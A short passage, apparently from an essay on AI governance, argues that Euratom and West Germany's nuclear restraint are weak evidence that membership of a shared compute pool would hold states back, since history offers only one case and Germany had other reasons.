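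She also repeats a warning from historians of the early nuclear age that they have only one case to study and cannot rerun it. The same is true of Euratom. West Germany had several other reasons not to build a bomb, so its restraint is weak evidence that membership of a compute pool would hold anyone back.
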